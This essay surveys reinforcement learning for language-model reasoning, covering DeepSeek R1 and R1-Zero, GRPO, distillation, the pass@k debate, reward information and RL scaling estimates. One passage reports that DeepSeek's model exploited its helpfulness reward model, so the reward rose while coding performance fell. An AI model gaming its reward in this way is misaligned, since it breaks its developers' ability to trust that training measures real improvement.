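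This behaviour was present before RL. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from, and its answers contained remarks such as "Aha" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". R1-Zero made such remarks more often, but the answers that contained them were not necessarily more accurate. There is a separate dispute over how much of R1-Zero's gain in accuracy was also within the base model's reach.

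Part of the growth in answer length may have been a side effect of GRPO. The original formula divides each answer's update by its length, so each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty it would receive in a wrong answer of 1,000. This favours long wrong answers over short ones. Liu and colleagues removed this division and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Wrong answers then stopped getting steadily longer, with no loss of accuracy. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect on GRPO as small, because the division by length also favours short correct answers and the two tendencies roughly balance.

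The extra length was useful. On problems from 93 mathematics competitions held in 2024, the finished R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o used 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Giving GPT-4o 64 attempts at each problem and taking its most common answer did not close the gap, raising its AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4% in DeepSeek's tests. A model can find and correct its mistakes during one long attempt, but it can't build on earlier work when each short attempt is separate.

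### Why the final R1 started with examples

To train R1 itself, DeepSeek returned to the base model and began with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. Guo and colleagues describe the reason as mainly "product-driven", since users prefer reasoning they can follow. The examples came largely from R1-Zero. The team kept its correct and readable answers, and human annotators and V3 rewrote them in a more natural style. The supervised stage therefore partly passed on what R1-Zero had learned through RL.

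DeepSeek next applied RL to reasoning questions, adding a reward for keeping to one language. This reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it to make the output more readable. It then fine-tuned the base model again on a broader dataset that included writing and other general tasks. The final stage was RL that combined rewards for checkable answers with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

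| Stage | AIME 2024 | IFEval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (replies preferred by an AI judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 after the first examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| After RL on reasoning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| After broader fine-tuning | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

Training on the first examples taught the model to follow instructions but lowered its AIME score below R1-Zero's, and RL then recovered most of the difference. The final RL stage barely improved the model's mathematics but made its replies much more popular, much as RLHF had done in 2022. Even so, R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, with 78.8% against 88.1%.

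The models probably did not get their AIME scores just by memorising published solutions. On the 2025 exam, held after R1 was trained, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%.

### Copying R1 beat RL on a smaller model

DeepSeek also compared two ways of teaching a smaller model to reason, both starting from Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It trained one version with more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, coding and science questions. It trained the other using only supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 samples generated with R1, a form of distillation, which means training one model to match the outputs of another.

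The distilled model scored higher than the RL version on every test, with 72.6% against 47.0% on the 2024 AIME and 57.2% against 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. This is probably because a small model seldom produces a long, successful solution for RL to reward, while a distilled model is trained on the teacher's solution token by token.

This result clearly favours supervised learning for anyone who wants a good small model and has access to a strong teacher. It is weaker evidence against RL in general, because RL had produced much of the skill that the small model copied, as it had for Gato. The comparison also leaves out the cost of training R1. The two methods can be combined, and Guo and colleagues expected that RL after distillation would improve the small models substantially. They concluded that distillation is economical but that going beyond existing abilities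 may still require stronger base models and more RL.

### Why RL worked this time

RL had disappointed many of the people who tried it outside games. GRPO made it cheaper to run, but the starting model and the reward probably mattered more to RL's later success than the algorithm did. In DeepSeek's own tests, PPO did almost as well as GRPO once the researchers had tuned it carefully.

Unlike the untrained network that RL failed to improve on ImageNet, DeepSeek-V3-Base could already solve 15.6% of AIME problems. At that success rate on a question, a group of 16 answers has a 93% chance of including at least one correct answer. Pretraining had also taught the model language, algebra and programming, so RL had to choose among plausible solutions instead of random strings of tokens. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025)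 gives a similar explanation and notes that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics, code and written reasoning.

The web pages in the training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek therefore ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1 and so could not have been trained on o1's reasoning. After RL, it scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. So RL could improve reasoning without examples from an earlier reasoning model, at least in a model with specialised mathematical pretraining. In DeepSeek's earlier attempts with other small models, answers had become longer and more repetitive but no more accurate.

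The other advantage was that checking answers was quick and stayed accurate during training. A program can easily compare 5.3 million numbers, whereas OpenAI's 40 contractors could not have judged that many answers. A correct answer also remains correct however much the model changes, but a model can learn to exploit a reward model. DeepSeek had this problem with its helpfulness reward model. The reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell, so the team used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

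School mathematics and programming contests therefore met most of Irpan's conditions for success, including plentiful practice and a reward that was frequent and hard to cheat. Ordinary software engineering met fewer of them. Its tests took so long to run that DeepSeek did little RL on it, and the improvement was much smaller than in mathematics and contests. On SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well a model fixes real bugs, V3 scored 42.0% and R1 49.2%.

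## Whether RL creates abilities or brings out existing ones, 2025–2026

RL greatly raised R1-Zero's AIME score. The model may have learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If RL mostly improves reliability, then pretraining determines which problems a model can solve, and RL only helps it solve them in fewer attempts. Researchers debated this throughout 2025 and 2026, relying mostly on one test.

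### The pass@k test

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

and a model's score on a benchmark is the average over all its problems. Suppose a base model solves every problem in a set 2% of the time. After RL, the model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest.

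| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% |
| 16 | 28% | 60% |
| 64 | 73% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is 30 times better with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 46 attempts. The trained model gives the same answers every time, so extra attempts don't help it. Researchers who use the test treat pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k at a large k as a measure of what the model can do at all.

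When k is large, a model can also get answers right by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 attempts. Programming problems are less vulnerable to this because a random program almost never passes a set of tests.

### Base models that overtake their RL-trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on models from 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They compared each base model with a version trained with RLVR, using problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RLVR versions scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter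 base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Two RL-trained models known for high AIME scores led their base models by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but lost that lead as k rose.

Lucky guesses explain little of this. The team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The base model answered 25 of these problems correctly and gave at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The RL model also answered 25 correctly, with sound reasoning for 23. The programming results followed the same pattern as the mathematics results.

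The damage grew with training. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Both can happen because, after RL, more problems had success rates near 100% and fewer had rates of 10% or 20%, but more also had a rate of zero. Similarly, in *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that across the models they tested, more questions lost all their verified solutions than gained a first one.

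Less varied output partly explains why RL models do worse than their base models at large k. Yue and colleagues made an RL model sample more randomly until its output was as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly at large k, but the base model still did better. Results were also similar across six RL algorithms, including PPO and GRPO.

The team also tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. It beat its base model at every k, so they concluded that distillation can add new reasoning patterns while current RLVR cannot. The claim about distillation is well supported. But the patterns R1 passed on could have come from its much larger pretraining run or from its own RL, and the comparison does not show which.

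One piece of the evidence that the RL model's solutions already existed in the base model is thin. The base model assigned those solutions a very high probability, but the measurement covered only two AIME problems.

### Why RL depends on what the model already samples

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a limit. The policy gradient uses only the model's own attempts, so training cannot reinforce a correct solution that never turns up in them. (GRPO has a version of this problem whenever a whole group of answers fails.)

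A language model gives every possible answer some probability, but a finite training run may never sample the rare ones. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and training includes 16 attempts at that problem on each of ten passes through the data, the chance that the solution appears even once is 1.6%. *MInTRL* (2026) states formally that, with a limited number of attempts, on-policy training behaves as though rewards for solutions too rare to appear did not exist. It proposes correcting some of the model's attempts so that rarer solutions appear in training, though the model may still be unable to learn reliably from solutions that are too improbable.

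*The Path Not Taken* (2025) proves that each on-policy update also keeps the new policy close to the current one, because it shifts probability among outputs the model already produces. Supervised fine-tuning has no such limit and can pull the model towards text it would never have written.

These limits apply to a single update, but a long run makes many updates, each building on the last. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to expert play this way, because self-play gave it some wins to reinforce at every level. By the theoretical argument, a model can't jump straight to a solution it never samples, but it might still reach one in stages if training rewards those stages.

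Because a network generalises, rewarding a solution to one problem also changes the probabilities of its answers to other problems, including ones that were not in the training set. A model can therefore get better at a task without ever having sampled a correct solution to it.

### Two tokens that recover most of a gain

If RL mainly brings out existing abilities, a method that uses less compute might bring them out too. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let the model write the rest, without changing its weights or giving it examples.

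For Olmo-3-7B, an open model, the two tokens were a full stop with two line breaks, and the word "Okay". They raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with RL. Qwen3-14B improved from 72% to 87% when its answers began with "Alright" and a comma. The team found these openings without needing correct answers. They listed openings the model was already fairly likely to use, sampled 16 answers to each of 30 practice problems, and kept the opening that led to the most agreement among the answers.

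RL raised the probability of the same openings, from 14% to 65% for Olmo and from 4% to 58% for Qwen. After the first two tokens, the base and RL models' predictions mostly matched when both were given the same preceding text. When the Olmo base model continued from an opening that the RL model had written, it matched the RL model's accuracy.

The openings work because of the models' training data. In the data for a late stage of Olmo's pretraining, 83% of the machine-written examples of reasoning begin with "Okay". The team replaced the word "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and repeated the training stage. Answers that started with "Chicken" were then correct 37.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% after training on the unedited sample.

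This is strong evidence that RL's gain on MATH-500 came largely from abilities the base model already had, but weaker evidence about where those abilities came from. Modern pretraining data contain reasoning written by other models. If those models were trained with RL, Olmo would have picked up some of RL's effects by imitation, as Gato did from its specialist teachers. Imitation of this kind cannot fully explain the abilities, because "Okay" already helped Olmo before the late training stage.

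### Harder problems need more than an opening

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested the same idea on 120 harder problems from AIME. Their RL run raised the one-attempt accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the base model begin its responses with "Alright" raised accuracy to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from RL.

In a further experiment, the base model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, the RL model's choice was used. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. Substitutions later in the answer mattered more than those at the start. Inserting words like "Wait" by simple rules instead did not have the same effect, and using the base model's own most likely token at those positions recovered only a small part of the gain.

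The result shows that RL's changes are concentrated in 4% of tokens, but it doesn't measure how much RL taught the model. Knowing which token to choose in those places could be a new skill. Similarly, a chess player who lets a grandmaster choose two moves in a fifty-move game changes only 4% of the moves but may win a game they would otherwise have lost.

The mixture also avoided some of RL's narrowing. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model. Running both models at every step takes too much compute for ordinary use, but the result suggests that RL can improve accuracy without losing so many rare solutions.

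### Twenty-nine problems, all solvable before RL

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards, judging each model by its single most likely answer. They then gave the base model 64 attempts at each problem.

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
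| Share of the 29 problems solved by the base model | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

So RL had not made any of the 29 newly solvable. But the base model already succeeded on almost a quarter of single attempts, which means it often solved these problems and happened to miss them. Finding no new ability there is weak evidence about problems the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts.

In a related experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model, much of the early gain came from formatting rather than reasoning. A short RL run raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share correct in any format changed much less. The team identified internal features that RL strengthened, most of them related to layout, such as step breaks and the marks around formulas. Strengthening these features directly in the original model,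 without any RL, raised the share of correct answers in the required format to 19.2%.

Many comparisons of base and RL models may underestimate how well the base model reasons. A base model that solves a problem but puts the answer in the wrong place gets no credit. This lowers its pass@1 and makes RL's effect on reasoning look larger than it is.

### Longer training

The experiment by Du and colleagues also gives a reason not to generalise from short runs. When they trained the chat model for another 2,000 steps after the apparent plateau, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so reasoning also improved, but more slowly than formatting. They describe this gain as modest but genuine. They measured it with one attempt per problem, so it remains unclear whether the model could already have solved the extra problems given more attempts.

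ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged RL, is the result researchers cite most often against Yue and colleagues' conclusion. Du and colleagues list it as evidence that long training can expand the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more RL would eventually let the trained model overtake the base model at large k. Training with 32 attempts per question instead of 8 had helped slightly, but not enough.

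### Practising single steps

A model may rarely solve a problem with several steps even if it can do each step some of the time. If it gets each step right 30% of the time and the problem has five steps, it succeeds 0.3^5 of the time, or about 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, it succeeds 0.7^5 of the time, or about 17%. Making each step 2.3 times as reliable therefore makes the model about 69 times as likely to solve the whole problem.

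Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested whether RL creates abilities or brings out existing ones. They invented four kinds of algebra so that the models could not have memorised the problems. In one, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base 7, and each expression is a distance forwards or backwards. Forward "ad" plus back "ef" means 3 steps forward and 33 back, so the answer is back "ec", or 30 steps back. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of roughly 3 to 12 billion parameters for 100 steps, only on problems with one operation. They then tested the models on problems with two to five operations.

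The team selected the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before RL. After RL, the models solved 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight, and their success rate on that 22.6% averaged about 60%. Accuracy on the separate steps was a good predictor of accuracy on the whole problem.

This fills the gap in the theoretical argument. Training contained no five-step problems, so it never rewarded a five-step solution, yet such solutions became common. The improvement came from steps that the model could already sample.

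Whether the result counts as a new ability depends on the number of attempts allowed. A model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 2%. With a success rate of 0.24%, the model in the example would have a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and a 91% chance in 1,000. Wang and Li's team call this a new capability because the base model could not solve the problems within a realistic budget. Someone who allowed 1,000 attempts could instead say that RL made an existing ability reliable.

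RL also made Llama and Gemma less accurate on some single operations they had previously mastered, while Qwen lost little accuracy. RL optimises average reward, so it can make a model worse at one skill if the gains on others are larger.

### Moving the boundary with a teacher's help

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, focused training on the problems that ordinary RL fails to use. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed to solve them. A teacher model then wrote solutions to ten problems that the model had barely solved and ten that it had narrowly failed to solve. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions, then trained it with GRPO on a range of problems near its limit. They ran this cycle three times.

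The new training raised average pass@256 on two years of the AIME and MATH-500 by 9.8 percentage points across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points, which agrees with Yue's finding. The five base models had left a total of 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts each. The new training made 226 of these solvable, but 350 problems in total were unsolved afterwards, so the models must also have lost the ability to solve 38 others.

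The ordinary RLVR models had no teacher, so the gains cannot be attributed to RL alone. The teacher's solutions may have supplied the new ideas, and RL may have trained the model to use them reliably. That would fit Yue's view that distillation can widen the range of problems a model can solve.

Some of the starting scores also look too low. One of the five models was distilled from a version of R1, yet it solved only 16.7% of the 2024 AIME problems with 256 attempts at each, which is worse than random guessing. DeepSeek's larger distilled model solved most of the same problems with one attempt. A limit on response length or a problem with answer format probably held the smaller model back. Training that fixed such a problem would appear to have widened the model's abilities.

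### Agents that can search

A model can in principle solve a mathematics problem using only what it knows, but an agent sometimes needs information that it can only get by acting. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it may have to search for the film to learn the director's name, then search for the director. An agent allowed only one search per attempt would then fail every time unless it already knew or guessed the answer.

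Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore varied both the number of attempts, k, and the number of rounds of searching in each attempt, T. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RL and another with supervised fine-tuning. Both versions trained on the same 200 questions, and the supervised version also saw expert searches for each one. For each kind of question, the table shows how many of 100 test questions each version solved at least once in 64 attempts. On the search questions, each attempt could include up to five searches.

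| Kind of question | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On tasks where one finding leads to the next, the RL agent did slightly worse than the starting model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%), moved ahead at around four attempts and had its largest lead at 64. This is the reverse of Yue's pattern. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expands what agents can do on such tasks.

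The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. The RL agent gained five questions and lost one. If RL had no effect and each of those six questions was equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen 22% of the time. On the mathematics questions, which played no part in the training, the agent gained three and lost three.

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more convincing. The RL agent solved nine dependent-search questions that the supervised agent missed, while the supervised agent solved only one that the RL agent missed. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The supervised agent's searches were also much less varied. It averaged 15 different search sequences in 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the RL agent. Copying 200 expert examples seems to have replaced the model's own strategies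 with a few narrow ones. This does not conflict with Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation widens a model's range more than RL does, because the distilled model they studied was trained on far more reasoning from a much stronger teacher.

Even here, RL did not teach the model longer chains of searches. Both the starting model and the RL agent gained little after two rounds. Zhai and colleagues suggest that RL shifted probability towards strategies the model already used and improved how it reasoned about what it found.

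### How many attempts count as an ability

Zhai and colleagues define the limit of a model's ability as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this definition means RL could add nothing, because any language model would eventually write every answer. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this problem and reply that their base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, a practical number for a laboratory.

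A laboratory can reasonably make 256 attempts at a problem, but a user also has to know which attempt was right. If a program can check the answers, as with code that has good tests, the user can run all 256 and keep the one that passes. With legal advice or a business plan, 255 bad answers and a good one may be less useful than a single fairly good answer. Choosing the most common answer does not solve this when the right answer is rare, as DeepSeek found with GPT-4o.

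Reliability matters even more on long jobs. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 80% of the time finishes the job about 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time. RL that produced this improvement would only have made the agent more reliable at steps it could already do, but the agent would now finish most of the jobs it used to fail.

The large-k test still helps predict how far RL can go. If RL only concentrates probability on solutions the base model finds within a few hundred attempts, its gains should run out once the RL model finds them on every attempt. In Yue's results, the RL models were still far from that point, with pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. The work on single steps suggests that the limit can move, because a model that has become reliable at short problems starts to succeed at longer ones, and a new round of RL can then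 reward those successes.

### Small models and short runs

Almost all of these experiments used models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Yue's largest model had 32 billion, while R1-Zero had 671 billion. The runs were also short. The single-step study used 100 training steps and the two-token study used 300, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero.

A larger pretrained model could give RL more scope both to bring out existing abilities and to create new ones. It knows more, so RL has more to bring out. It also succeeds more often on hard problems, which gives RL more successes to reinforce and more short skills to combine. DeepSeek's early attempts at RL on small models made answers longer but not better, so when a study finds no new abilities in a small model, the reason may partly be that small models are hard to train with RL.

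The training problems matter too. Many of Yue's mathematics models were trained on GSM8K and the MATH collection, where the base model already had a good chance of success, so their results don't test what happens when a developer keeps supplying harder problems as the model improves. Outside researchers cannot easily check this in the most capable systems, because the leading US companies do not release the base models needed for the comparison. The small-model studies are therefore good evidence that a short RL run on familiar problems mostly brings out existing abilities, but they are a poor guide to long runs on frontier models.

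### The mathematical discoveries of 2026

AI systems trained with both prediction and RL have now solved problems that no human had solved. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A model also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that people can check it very quickly but would be very unlikely to find it by brute force. These results show that such systems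 can do more than repeat solutions from their training data, but they don't settle what RL contributed, because nobody has separated its effect from those of larger models, long searches and human guidance. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A direct test would give the same model without RL the same guidance and computing budget. If it failed, RL would have been necessary for the discovery in practice, even if the model had some small probability of producing every step of the proof before RL began.

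## How much a model can learn from a reward, 2025–2026

Experiments on small models can measure what a model learned from a particular RL run. Counting the information in the rewards gives the most a model could learn from RL. This information is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For the same computing power, one verdict on an answer of thousands of tokens seems to supply far less information than feedback on every token. That would make RL an inefficient way to learn and perhaps a narrow one.

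### Three bits per token or one bit per attempt

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated the difference in an October 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token at the start of pretraining. Once the model knows how common each token is, about 11 bits remain. Later it can usually make a good guess from the context, and Ord thinks each token offers about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

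He checked this figure against GPT-4, assuming it had about 10^12 weights, or 3 × 10^13 bits of storage, and was trained on about 10^13 tokens. That also comes to 3 bits per token. The match is only weak support, because a weight can take up 32 bits of storage without holding 32 bits of knowledge.

Ord estimated RL's information per token from the length of an attempt. DeepSeek's R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and a May 2025 version wrote about 23,000. A pass/fail reward carries at most 1 bit, so an attempt of 10,000 tokens yields at most 0.0001 bits per token. Agents need much longer attempts. When METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, tested OpenAI's o3, it allowed about 16 million tokens per task, and the model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that an attempt at such a task takes about a million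 output tokens, so it yields at most a millionth of a bit per token. By these numbers, late pretraining supplies between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token as RL does.

Ord cautions that these are upper limits and that a model may learn less than either method offers. Developers can give partial credit, which lets a reward carry more than one bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a score. A teacher model that grades every token would avoid the limit. Some bits are also more useful than others. The exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board counts as information but is of little use, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task.

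### What a pass or a fail reveals

One bit per attempt is the best case. As with self-play, the yield falls as p, the probability that the model gives the right answer, moves away from one half. Showing the model the right answer provides the first quantity below. Telling it only whether its own answer was right provides, on average, the second:

$$I_{\text{answer}} = -\log_2 p, \qquad I_{\text{pass/fail}} = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

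| Chance of giving the right answer | Model sees the right answer | Model learns only pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.0002 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |

The top row describes an untrained model that has to complete "The sky is" with a single token. The right answer gives it about 90,000 times as much information as a verdict does. This gap doesn't depend on the length of the attempt, so a low success rate and long attempts are separate problems whose effects multiply. Pretraining reduces the first problem by raising the success rate, p, before RL begins.

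The bottom row of the table seems to favour RL only because the two formulas measure different things. The first gives the surprise at seeing the right answer when the model gave it probability p, while the second averages the surprise over passing and failing. The verdict can't contain more information than the correct answer, because anyone who sees the correct answer can also work out whether their own was correct.

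If a question has only two possible answers, a fail reveals the right one, so both methods provide the same information whatever p is. A fair comparison averages over all the possible right answers. If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, seeing the right answer provides 1.5 bits on average, and a pass/fail verdict on the model's own guess provides about 0.9. For the untrained model with 100,000 equally likely tokens, the figures stay at 16.6 and 0.0002 bits. Averaging this way therefore removes RL's apparent advantage at high success rates but leaves its large disadvantage at low ones.

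### A few bits about the right thing

Several studies of small models found large gains after only 100 to 300 steps of RL, even though, by these calculations, the reward provides few bits of information. The most likely explanation is that those bits are about the task itself. The reward depends only on whether the solution worked, whereas a model predicting a page of text has to learn about spelling, layout and the author's habits, most of which don't affect whether it can solve an equation.

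A few bits of information can also have a large effect when the alternatives already exist. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one entry from a list of a million, but they don't contain enough information to write the list. If pretraining supplies the alternatives and RL selects among them, RL should need a strong base model, which it does. It should also produce large gains on the tasks that earn rewards and little change on other tasks.

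In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how little a model has to store to benefit from RL. They froze the 7.6 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a small correction to the weight matrices. They built the correction from fixed random mixtures of the directions in which each matrix already acts most strongly. Training could change only 13 numbers, which set the strength of the mixtures throughout the network and take up 26 bytes (208 bits) in total.

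Training just 13 parameters with RL raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, RL reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that RL does better because a worked solution doesn't indicate which of its features matter, so a model that imitates it has to store the irrelevant ones too. In RL, useful features appear more often in successful attempts, and the rest average out.

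The run involved about 90,000 attempts (7,500 problems, four attempts at each, three passes through the data), so its rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. The improvement fitted into 208 bits, so a shortage of information in the rewards did not limit this run.

The GSM8K result may overstate how much the model learned. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model scores 88.2% before any training, so the starting figure of 76% may partly reflect how the model presented its answers. The results on harder tests are more informative. Training the 13 numbers on competition problems raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the gain from training every weight. For a mathematics model of the same size, full training raised the average by 22 points, and training 196 numbers achieved only 29% of that gain. A model seems to need to store more when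 RL has to improve it more.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports a similar contrast at a larger scale. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weight matrices and adds to each one the product of two thin matrices. It trains only these thin matrices, which together form an adapter. In supervised training on large datasets, small adapters ran out of capacity and learned more slowly. In RL on mathematics, even the smallest adapters did as well as training every weight. The company had expected this from the information argument. Its run on the MATH collection used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the model could learn at most 320,000 bits, and the smallest adapter had 3 million parameters.

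An adapter's structure matters as well as its size. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) found that standard LoRA was stable at small sizes but failed abruptly at larger ones. Two adapters with a different structure stayed stable over a wider range of sizes and rivalled full training while changing less than 0.6% of the weights.

So Ord appears to be right that RL delivers little information, but a little can greatly improve a model that is already close to the required behaviour. Some runs may also use more computing power than they need. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports that a model's weights move in nearly a straight line during RL, and that extending the line from the first 15% of a run could match the full run's results on mathematics tests.

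### Reading OpenAI's charts

How much RL improves performance for the compute it uses is a separate question that has to be measured. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME, one showing the effect of more RL compute and the other the effect of more inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, worked out that each axis covered a hundredfold increase. That increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

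Each tenfold increase in inference was therefore worth about 30 points, and each tenfold increase in RL about 16. If a tenfold increase gains half as much, the same improvement takes twice as many of them, which squares the required increase in compute. Ord concludes that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more RL compute. That figure is approximate, since a gain of 16.5 points per tenfold increase in RL would make it about 4,000. A chart from the launch of o3 gives some support, showing that four tenfold increases in RL raised accuracy on another version of the AIME from about 26% to 88%.

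He also compared RL with pretraining. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Other researchers had estimated that an increase of that size improves a model about as much as using 1,000 times more inference compute. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does for the same improvement, matching the jump between GPT generations would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

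Scaling up RL was cheap at first because companies had spent so little on it. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training by only about 9%. If it costs as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI in July 2025 suggested that RL for Grok 4 had already cost as much as pretraining. Ord thought that other companies might get one more jump in reasoning ability before the cheap gains ended, and that most improvement after that would have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 came after this forecast, but no one can use them to test it without knowing how much RL and inference went into them.

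### How firm is the 10,000-fold estimate?

The research group Epoch AI replied in February 2026 with *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* Epoch AI accepts that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already do, and that RL helps largely by making longer reasoning productive. But it considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin, because the charts have few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the total cost, and methods and training tasks have probably improved a lot since.

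If a better method doubled the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, going from 20% to 80% would take about 100 times more compute instead of 10,000. Epoch AI cites a published comparison in which one RL method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, although that study used much less compute than o1 or o3.

Epoch AI also doubts that inference will stay expensive, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million. The newer model charged more per token, so the cost fell roughly threefold in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold per year. It warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small distilled models, which tend to be less robust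 in other uses. Even if using a model does become cheaper, RL could still be a poor way to turn more training compute into more ability.

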